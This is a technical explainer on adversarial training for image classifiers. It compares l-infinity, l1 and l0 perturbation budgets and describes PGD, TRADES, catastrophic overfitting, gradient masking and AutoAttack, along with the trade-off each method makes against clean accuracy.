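# Adversarial training against l-infinity, l1 and l0 attacks, and what each costs in clean accuracy

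## What is a threat model, and what does adversarial training do?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models resist deliberate tampering with their inputs. During training, an attack algorithm alters each input, within a fixed limit, so that the model is likely to misclassify it. The model then learns from the altered input paired with the correct label. Most work on the method concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, but it also applies to malware detectors and other classifiers.

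An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause an error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by shifting every value in a photograph of a panda by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. A person cannot tell the altered copy from the original, but GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, labelled the copy a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces this example.

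Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves each of $n$ values by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum increases by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Each change is too small to notice, but the total can be large because even a small image has thousands of values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work on them.

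### Threat models and budgets

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. One attacker may accept any wrong label, while a malware author cares only that a malicious file is classified as harmless. The usual, pessimistic assumption is a "white-box" attacker who has the model and all its parameters, because a defence that works only while its design is secret fails once the design leaks.

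The attacker's capabilities need a limit, because an attacker without one could replace the panda with a photograph of a real gibbon. The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation the threat model allows, under a chosen measure of size. It must be small enough that the correct label doesn't change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

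A stated budget also makes a defence testable, because an attack that succeeds within the budget refutes the defender's claim. Carlini and colleagues do not count an attack that exceeds the budget as a break, since the defender never claimed to resist it, though it may still be useful to know about. Attack success rates measured under different threat models are therefore not directly comparable, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the same point about attacks on those systems.

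### Four measures of a change

Write the perturbation as a list of numbers $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$, one for each input value. Four measures of its size are in common use:

- The l-infinity size is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. An l-infinity budget lets the attacker alter every value, but none by more than $\epsilon$.
- The l1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$. The attacker can spend an l1 budget on a few large changes or spread it over many small ones.
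- The l2 size is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- The l0 size is the number of entries that change at all. An l0 budget puts no limit on how far each of them moves, beyond the valid range of the input.

For colour images, l0 distance can be either the number of colour values that differ or the number of pixels that differ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, and most later work on sparse attacks does the same.

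The formula $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$ gives the l1 and l2 sizes of a perturbation $\delta$ when $p$ is 1 or 2, and approaches the l-infinity size as $p$ grows. All three are norms, which requires, among other things, that doubling a perturbation doubles its size. People call the l0 count the "l0 norm", but it isn't a norm, because doubling the strength of a change to five pixels still leaves five changed pixels.

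The set of perturbations within an l-infinity, l1 or l2 budget is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed perturbations stays inside the set. The l0 set is not convex. For example, a budget of one pixel allows changing only the top-left pixel or only the bottom-right one, but the halfway point between those two perturbations changes both pixels by half as much, which exceeds the budget.

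*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the l0 set as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of pixels to change. If an image has three greyscale pixels and the attacker may change two, the set consists of three planes that cross at the original image. With 1,024 pixels and a budget of 20, there are about $5.5 \times 10^{41}$ pieces. This structure makes the set hard to search with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, which takes small steps that raise the model's error and returns to the allowed set after each one. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) notes that such methods usually fail to find strong perturbations in the l0 set efficiently.

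The l1 set is roughly the convex version of the l0 set. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved that the smallest convex set containing all the allowed l0 changes is the intersection of the valid input range and an l1-like shape. This shape is an ordinary l1 ball when the original input lies in the middle of its range. Unlike an l0 budget, however, an l1 budget does not limit how many pixels the attacker can change.

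### The budgets on a real image

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so 3,072 values in all, scaled here from 0 to 1. The usual l-infinity budget for these images is 8/255, or about 0.031. Example budgets for the other two attacks are 12 for l1 and 20 pixels for l0.

| Change to the image | Pixels changed | l1 size | l2 size | l-infinity size |
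|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 1,024 | about 96 | about 1.74 | 0.031 |
| 12 values go from 0 to 1 | 4 to 12 | 12 | about 3.46 | 1 |
| Every value moves by 1/256 | 1,024 | 12 | about 0.22 | 0.004 |
| 20 pixels swing from black to white | 20 | 60 | about 7.75 | 1 |

The first change stays within the l-infinity budget, but its l1 size is eight times the l1 budget and it alters every pixel. Concentrating the full l1 budget on twelve values exceeds the l-infinity budget by a factor of more than 30. Spreading it evenly moves each value by about 1/255, which no viewer would notice, but alters 1,024 pixels when the l0 budget allows 20. The last row gives the largest l1 size that changing 20 pixels can produce. Mid-grey pixels can move only half as far, but changing 20 of them can still produce an l1 size of 30, well over the budget of 12.

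So none of these three sets contains another. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives the general condition for l1 and l-infinity. With $d$ input values, neither set contains the other when the l1 budget is between $\epsilon_\infty$ and $d\,\epsilon_\infty$. For CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, that range is 0.031 to 96.4.

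In practice, attacks reach the regions where the l1 and l-infinity budgets do not overlap. Croce and Hein attacked normally trained models within the l1 and l-infinity budgets of their experiments, and found that none of the l1 adversarial examples lay within the l-infinity budget, and none of the l-infinity ones within the l1 budget. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) observes that if one set had been inside the other, training against the larger would have been enough for both.

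Budgets with the same numerical value can therefore differ in strength. A budget of 1 under l-infinity permits any image. Under l1 it permits one value to go from 0 to 1, or the same total change spread over several values, and under l0 it permits one pixel to be replaced. Comparisons of strength across measures therefore rest on experiment or judgement. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of defended and undefended image classifiers, calls the customary l2 budget of 0.5 a weaker threat than l-infinity at 8/255. That is reasonable because the l-infinity attacker can reach an l2 size of 1.74, but only the l2 attacker can change a single value by 0.4.

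Each limit roughly matches a real-world threat. Adding faint noise across a whole picture to get it past a filter for explicit images fits the l-infinity limit. A few broken pixels on an LED screen, which Zhong and Liu mention as a way to fool an object detector, fit l0. The l1 limit has no equally obvious example in images, but it suits a malware author who adds features to a malicious app. If the detector records each feature as 0 or 1, each addition increases both the l1 and l0 distances by exactly 1. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats imperfectly and that resisting attacks within them does not make a model safe against realistic attackers. They defend the limits because a model that fails against these attacks will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

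### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss, where the loss $L$ is a number measuring how wrong the model's prediction is. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average. For a training set of $N$ examples, the objective becomes:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_j \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x_j + \delta_j, y_j)$$

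Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th training input, $y_j$ its correct label, $\delta_j$ the perturbation the attacker adds to $x_j$, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of perturbations the threat model allows. For images, every value of $x_j + \delta_j$ must usually also stay between 0 and 1.

The inner maximization is the attack. It holds the model fixed and searches the allowed set for the perturbation that increases the loss most on a given input. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those perturbed inputs. In practice the two steps alternate. The algorithm attacks a batch of training inputs, updates the model on the perturbed batch, then attacks the next batch using the updated model.

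If the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations of an input is small, then none of them can fool the model, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody can compute this maximum for a large network, so training relies on the best perturbation that an attack such as PGD can find. If that attack is weak, the trained model may resist few others.

It might seem simpler to train on random noise of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.25 on the change to each value. A normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of the examples from their one-step gradient attack. Training with random changes of plus or minus the limit gave an error of 86.2%, hardly better. Training on a mixture of clean inputs and the attack's own outputs brought the error down to 17.9%. Random changes mostly cancel out in the model's sums, while the attacker's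 all push the same way. (The 17.9% applies to that one-step attack, which is weaker than PGD.)

The objective does not specify $\mathcal{S}$. An l-infinity ball, an l1 ball and an l0 set each give a different inner search and a different trained model, and the objective provides no guarantee against perturbations outside the chosen set. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) observe in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that the successful defences they knew of were each built for one type of perturbation and typically provided no guarantee against others.

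### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the trained model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, a standard benchmark for robust models, that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. Researchers therefore run an attack and report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might cause more errors.

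Stronger attacks lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. Within the same budget of 8/255, the model kept 56.1% accuracy against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, so the 20-step attack made it misclassify about 48% of the images it had classified correctly. Some papers report this percentage, called the attack success rate, instead of robust accuracy.

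To make results comparable, Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four varied attacks, each run on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, as of April 2026, one model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack, which places it below another model at 73.71%. An undefended network on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

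The rival's clean accuracy is 93.68%, barely one percentage point below the undefended model's. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the rival is a much larger network and was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. Bunzel argues that clean accuracy means little without a suitable undefended baseline, which papers on robustness seldom give. Mądry and colleagues' network has such a baseline. The same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training, about 8 points higher than with adversarial training.

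## How does training against small changes to every input value work?

Most research on adversarial training uses an l-infinity budget. Of the 186 robust models that Bunzel compared, 166 come from l-infinity leaderboards. An l-infinity budget limits the change to each input value separately, so an attack can set the change to each value independently. As a result, the inner search of the min-max objective takes little enough compute to run on every training image.

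### The attack step

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one entry per input value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

Each term of the sum involves a single input value. With $|\delta_i|$ limited to $\epsilon$, the term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which adds $\epsilon |g_i|$ to the loss. The best perturbation under the linear approximation is therefore $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. Even a value with a tiny gradient moves by the full $\epsilon$, because the limit applies to each value separately.

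This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It would be exact if the gradient were the same everywhere within the budget. In a real network the gradient changes as the input moves, so PGD takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big)$$

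A second clipping keeps every value of $x+\delta$ within the valid range. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a value of 100 whose gradient stays positive goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there because of the budget. If its gradient turns negative at 106, the next step takes it back to 104. A value of 252 can rise only to 255, the top of the valid range.

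PGD could still stop at a low peak, since the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, and none found a much higher one. The team conjectured that a model that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. The experiment can't rule out a rare high peak that gradients don't lead to.

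### From one step to many

The idea of optimizing for the worst case is much older than neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Others had applied it to neural networks by 2015, but they considered the inner maximization too hard to solve and used a linear approximation instead, which amounts to training on one-step attacks.

Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training fails at larger budgets. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 8/255, it learned to recognize the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples produced the far more resistant network described in the previous section.

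The size of the network also mattered. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. A robust model has to separate whole boxes around the training images instead of single points, which takes a more complicated decision boundary. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues therefore made their network's layers ten times wider.

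### The training loop and its cost

A typical run on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 training images and add a small random perturbation to each.
2. Hold the model's parameters fixed and run about 10 PGD steps on each image, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size near 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce this loss, and discard the perturbed images.
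5. Continue with the next batch, for about 100 passes through the training set.

Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares methods for updating the parameters, still uses a budget of 8/255, 10 steps and 100 passes, but its attack adapts the step size automatically.

Step 4 treats the perturbed images as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

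Most of the computation happens in step 2. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network for each image, and so does the parameter update. Ordinary training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs takes 5 million of these forward-backward pairs, and training with 10-step PGD takes 55 million.

Longer training can also reduce robustness. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, the robust accuracy of a small network (PreActResNet-18) fell from 45.81% at its best point to 41.73% at the end of training, while its clean accuracy rose from 78.60% to 82.37%. This gradual decline is called robust overfitting, and the usual remedy is to keep the version of the model that performs best on held-out images.

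### TRADES

PGD training uses only perturbed images, and it has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, provide one. They split the errors under attack into two groups: inputs that the model already misclassifies without an attack, and inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each group:

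$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \Big[ L(f_\theta(x_j), y_j) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta_j\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x_j), f_\theta(x_j+\delta_j)) \Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities for input $x$. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalizes any difference between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed images.

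The attack inside TRADES therefore looks for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, whatever the correct label is. It can't start from the clean image, because there the difference between the clean and perturbed predictions is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so the algorithm first adds a little random noise. Because the second term doesn't use the label, unlabelled images can contribute to it.

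The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance. At zero, TRADES is ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of weights and attacked each model with 20-step PGD:

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight grows, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. On a larger network with a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust and 84.92% clean accuracy. The model of Mądry and colleagues had 47.04% robust accuracy under the same kind of attack and 87.30% clean accuracy. With a weight of 1, TRADES did slightly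 better than that model on both measures.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy with inputs on a line whose correct label switches every $\epsilon$, the attacker's budget. A classifier that follows the switches makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can always push an input to the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but attacks can't change its answer. The example shows that a trade-off can exist, but it lets the correct label change within the budget, which a sensible threat model rules out. It therefore doesn't explain why models lose clean accuracy on photographs at a budget of 8/255, where a person sees no change.

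### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training needs only 2 passes per image, compared with 11 for 10-step training, so researchers have kept trying to make it work. The main obstacle is catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in which the model resists the one-step attack used in training but fails against stronger ones. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports such a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, the model's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so monitoring FGSM accuracy alone would have missed the collapse.

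They traced the collapse to the linear approximation behind FGSM. To test linearity, they measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point within the budget. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. During the collapse, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass. FGSM was then following a gradient that was accurate only at the starting point, so it no longer produced strong attacks for the model to train on.

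The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified faint noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

Wong and colleagues had earlier proposed starting FGSM from a random point, and believed that the more varied perturbations prevented the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start only postponed it. Training now worked up to a budget of 9/255 instead of 6/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. They also showed that the random start helped because it made the average perturbation shorter, not because it added variety. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% with the random start. A shorter step stays closer to the region where the linear approximation holds.

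The paper's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at every budget tested, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM, which loses much of the time FGSM saves.

A cheaper remedy changes the norm. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, start from the observation that one-step training collapses under l-infinity budgets but not under l2. They measure how concentrated the gradient is with

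$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

This number is 1 if the whole gradient falls on a single input value, and equals the number of input values if the gradient is spread evenly across them. It drops sharply when the collapse begins. When the gradient is concentrated on a few values, FGSM still moves thousands of others by the full $\epsilon$, which makes the perturbation much longer but hardly raises the loss.

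Their attack uses an lp budget with $p$ between 2 and infinity:

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

As $p$ goes to infinity, this becomes FGSM. At $p=2$, each value moves in proportion to its gradient. No fixed $p$ worked well everywhere, since values of 32 and above eventually led to collapse and values of 2 or 4 gave only 20–40% robust accuracy. The method therefore chooses $p$ for each image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated. Training takes 2% longer than with FGSM. On CIFAR-10 it reached 49.62% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, although that result also needed a noisy start and an extra term in the loss.

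These results support the concentration explanation, but the earlier explanation about length could also account for them, because lowering $p$ while keeping $\epsilon$ fixed also shrinks the perturbation. At $p=32$ and $\epsilon=8/255$, an even change to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can move each by only about 6.2/255.

The collapse also occurs on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, but the evidence there is less consistent. Mehouachi and Jabari report that, at a budget of 6/255, robust accuracy ended at 0.08% with plain FGSM training, 16.49% with a random start and 19.79% with their own method. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the opposite at the same budget, where training collapsed with the random start but not with plain FGSM. They did not repeat the run with different random seeds because of the computation required.

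### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

A model that has undergone catastrophic overfitting shows gradient masking, a wider problem in which gradient-based attacks fail to find adversarial examples that exist, so the model appears more robust than it is. Masking can be deliberate or accidental, and something as simple as the scale of the model's outputs may cause it.

A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. For an image with correct class $y$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

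$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0. The gradient then rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any predictions.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this flaw. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, but other attacks reduced it to about 40%.

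They built AutoAttack to catch such failures without tuning for each model. Its four attacks are:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point found so far.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, which divides the gap between the correct class and its rival by another gap between scores. Rescaling all the scores cancels out, so it can't hide the gradient.
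- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients at all, so masking them does not stop it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One model fell from a reported robust accuracy of 31.4% to 0%. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss had left that model at 89.48%, so the choice of loss alone determined whether it appeared highly robust or not robust at all.

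Models from plain adversarial training lost much less accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. This is the best evidence that PGD training produces real robustness within its perturbation budget.

RobustBench, the leaderboard that grew out of these tests, also restricts which defences may enter. According to Croce and colleagues, a model must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimization loop during prediction. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

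### Where results stand

The CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% on RobustBench dates from 2024 and is almost 30 points above the model of Mądry and colleagues. Much of the gain since 2020 seems to come from additional training images, most of them synthetic. The leaderboard allows a rough comparison, because several entries use the same two architectures, WideResNet-28-10 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16 (the numbers give the depth and the width). Each cell shows robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets:

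| Training images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | no comparable entry | 57.14% (85.29%) |
| With 100 million generated images (2021) | 63.38% (87.50%) | 66.10% (88.74%) |
| With images from a better generator (2023) | 67.31% (92.44%) | 70.69% (93.25%) |

For the larger network, WideResNet-70-16, generated images added 9 points of robust accuracy in 2021 and more than 13 by 2023. It beat the smaller network by about 3 points when both had generated images. Size helped less without them. A WideResNet-34-20 from the same 2020 work reached 56.82%, only 0.3 points below the WideResNet-70-16. A small PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images reached 58.50%, which is higher than the large network without them. The training recipes also changed between these years, so the generated images can't explain all of the improvement.

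The generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists their use as an established addition to adversarial training, alongside softened labels and perturbing the model's weights. The extra images probably help because they reduce robust overfitting. They also raised clean accuracy, by 8 points for the larger network, so the trade-off that TRADES controls can vary for a given architecture.

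Robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet, although the usual budget there is only 4/255. In Croce and Hein's 2020 AutoAttack tests, a ResNet-50 had 27.6% robust and 63.4% clean accuracy. The 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.69% robust and 73.12% clean accuracy. The number of classes is probably part of the reason. At a budget of 8/255, average robust accuracy is 53.44% on CIFAR-10 but 32.12% on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes instead of ten. ImageNet images also have about 150,000 input values, nearly fifty times as many as CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker can combine far more small changes.

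## Why is training against an l1 budget harder?

Unlike an l-infinity budget, an l1 budget is a single total shared by all the input values, so an attack must also divide it among them. This makes the inner search harder. If the search always divides the budget in the same way, the trained model may have little resistance to attacks that divide it differently.

### The steepest step changes one value

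Under the linear approximation from the previous section, the attack maximizes $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, now subject to $\sum_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$. Spending an amount $b$ of the budget on value $i$ raises the loss by $b|g_i|$. The best choice is therefore to spend everything on the value with the largest gradient:

$$\delta_j = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j) \;\text{ for }\; j = \arg\max_i |g_i|, \qquad \delta_i = 0 \;\text{ for all other } i$$

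If the two largest gradients are 5.0 and 4.9, the second value still gets nothing.

PGD built on this step changes one value per iteration, which Tramèr and Boneh call inefficient. Ten iterations can change at most ten values of an image, each by at most 1, so the attack can't use all of an l1 budget of 12.

Their alternative, SLIDE (sparse l1 descent), updates a chosen fraction of the values at each step, such as the 1% with the largest gradients. It moves them all by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss, skipping values already at 0 or 1 that would leave the valid range. It then projects the perturbation back onto the l1 ball, the set of perturbations within the budget. For a CIFAR-10 image, the top 1% is 31 of the 3,072 values. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) ran SLIDE with a budget of 12 and a total step size of 3.06, which moves each of the 31 values by about 0.1.

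### The valid range cuts into the l1 ball

Image values must stay between 0 and 1, so a perturbation must lie in the l1 ball and also keep the image inside this 0–1 box. The box matters little for an l-infinity budget of 8/255, since it restricts only values within 8/255 of either end. An l1 ball of radius 12, however, includes perturbations that move a single value by 12, although no value can move by more than 1 within the box. Croce and Hein argue that earlier l1 versions of PGD were weaker than necessary because they did not fully account for the box.

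Suppose an image has three values, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, with gradients of 5, 3 and 1, and the attack has a budget of 0.6. The steepest step for the plain l1 ball adds 0.6 to the first value, but clipping reduces the result from 1.5 to 1. The attack has then used only 0.1 of its budget, and the loss rises by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A better step adds 0.1 to the first value and the remaining 0.5 to the second, which raises the loss by 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0, four times as much.

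The same rule gives the steepest step for any image. The attack ranks the values by the size of their gradients, then pushes each one in turn to the end of its range until the budget runs out. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) used the cut ball before *Mind the Box* did. It describes an l1 attack that also ranks the values and computes how far each can move before it reaches the edge of the box.

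Croce and Hein calculated how many values the steepest step changes. If image values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each has room to move by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 should cover about 24 of them. The exact expected number is 24.67. This partly justifies updating 31 values at a time in SLIDE, which Tramèr and Boneh chose to do for efficiency.

### Returning to the allowed set

After each step, the attack must bring the perturbation back into the allowed set. Earlier attacks did this in two stages, first projecting onto the l1 ball and then clipping to the 0–1 range. The first stage shrinks every change by the same amount $\lambda$ and sets any change smaller than $\lambda$ to zero.

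Suppose a step on the three-value image proposes changes of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. To reduce the total to the budget of 0.6, $\lambda$ has to be 0.45, which leaves changes of 0.55, 0.05 and 0. Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1. The final perturbation has an l1 size of 0.15, a quarter of the budget.

The exact projection counts only the part of each change that fits inside the box. If $u_i$ is the proposed change to value $i$ and $r_i$ is the room it has in that direction, the projection looks for the $\lambda$ that satisfies

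$$\sum_i \max\big(0,\; \min(|u_i| - \lambda,\; r_i)\big) = \epsilon$$

In the example, $\lambda = 0.15$ gives changes of 0.1, 0.35 and 0.15, which add up to the full 0.6. If the proposed changes already fit the budget once clipped, $\lambda$ is zero. The calculation mainly involves sorting a list, so it takes about as long as projecting onto the plain l1 ball.

Croce and Hein proved that the two-stage method never produces a perturbation with a larger l1 size than the exact projection. The difference in size was greatest in their simulations when a step updated fewer than about 50 values, as SLIDE does on CIFAR-10. In those cases, the two-stage result fell well inside the allowed set, while the exact projection stayed on its boundary. Switching to the exact projection also made SLIDE slightly stronger.

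### l1-APGD

SLIDE updates the same fraction of values at every step, and no single fraction suits every model. Croce and Hein tried five fractions between 0.1% and 10% on twelve CIFAR-10 models. The attack was strongest at 1% for eight models, 3% for three and 0.1% for one. An attack with few iterations would also make slow progress if each step changed only about 24 values, the number recommended in theory.

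Their attack, l1-APGD, adapts Auto-PGD to the cut l1 ball and adjusts the fraction as it runs:

1. It starts by updating 20% of the values, with a step size equal to the whole budget.
2. At regular intervals it counts how many values differ from the original in the best perturbation so far, and sets the next updates to two thirds of that number.
3. If the number of updated values has stopped falling, it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the budget. Otherwise it returns to the full step size and resumes from the best perturbation.
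4. After every step it applies the exact projection.

Early steps therefore change many values, and later ones refine a few. With a budget of 12, the final updates change about 24 values on average, which is close to the theoretical number even though the algorithm doesn't enforce it.

A stronger variant starts with three times the real budget, then reduces it to twice the real budget and finally to the real budget. The strongest perturbations probably lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, which are hard to reach from inside it. A larger ball contains these points in its interior, where the search can move more freely. With 100 steps, this variant reduced robust accuracy further than the best of the five SLIDE settings on eleven of the twelve models. The exception had heavy gradient masking.

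### l1-AutoAttack

Many papers had tested l1 robustness with SLIDE or similar attacks, so the robustness they reported was probably too high. Croce and Hein therefore built an l1 version of AutoAttack with the same four parts as the original. Two are l1-APGD, run on the cross-entropy loss and on the loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores, with five runs of 100 steps each. The third is FAB, which already had an l1 version. The fourth is a new l1 version of the gradient-free Square Attack, which makes 5,000 queries to the model per image. It makes each random change three times the allowed size, then projects it back within the budget, which concentrates the perturbation on fewer values and makes the attack more effective.

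To check l1-AutoAttack, they compared it with the combined results of five other attacks (EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and the Pointwise Attack), counting an image as correct only if the model withstood all five. At a budget of 12, l1-AutoAttack gave an equal or lower robust accuracy on eight of the twelve models and was at most 0.7 points higher on the other four, with less than half the computation. Each of the five attacks, used alone, overestimated the robust accuracy of at least one model by more than 10 points.

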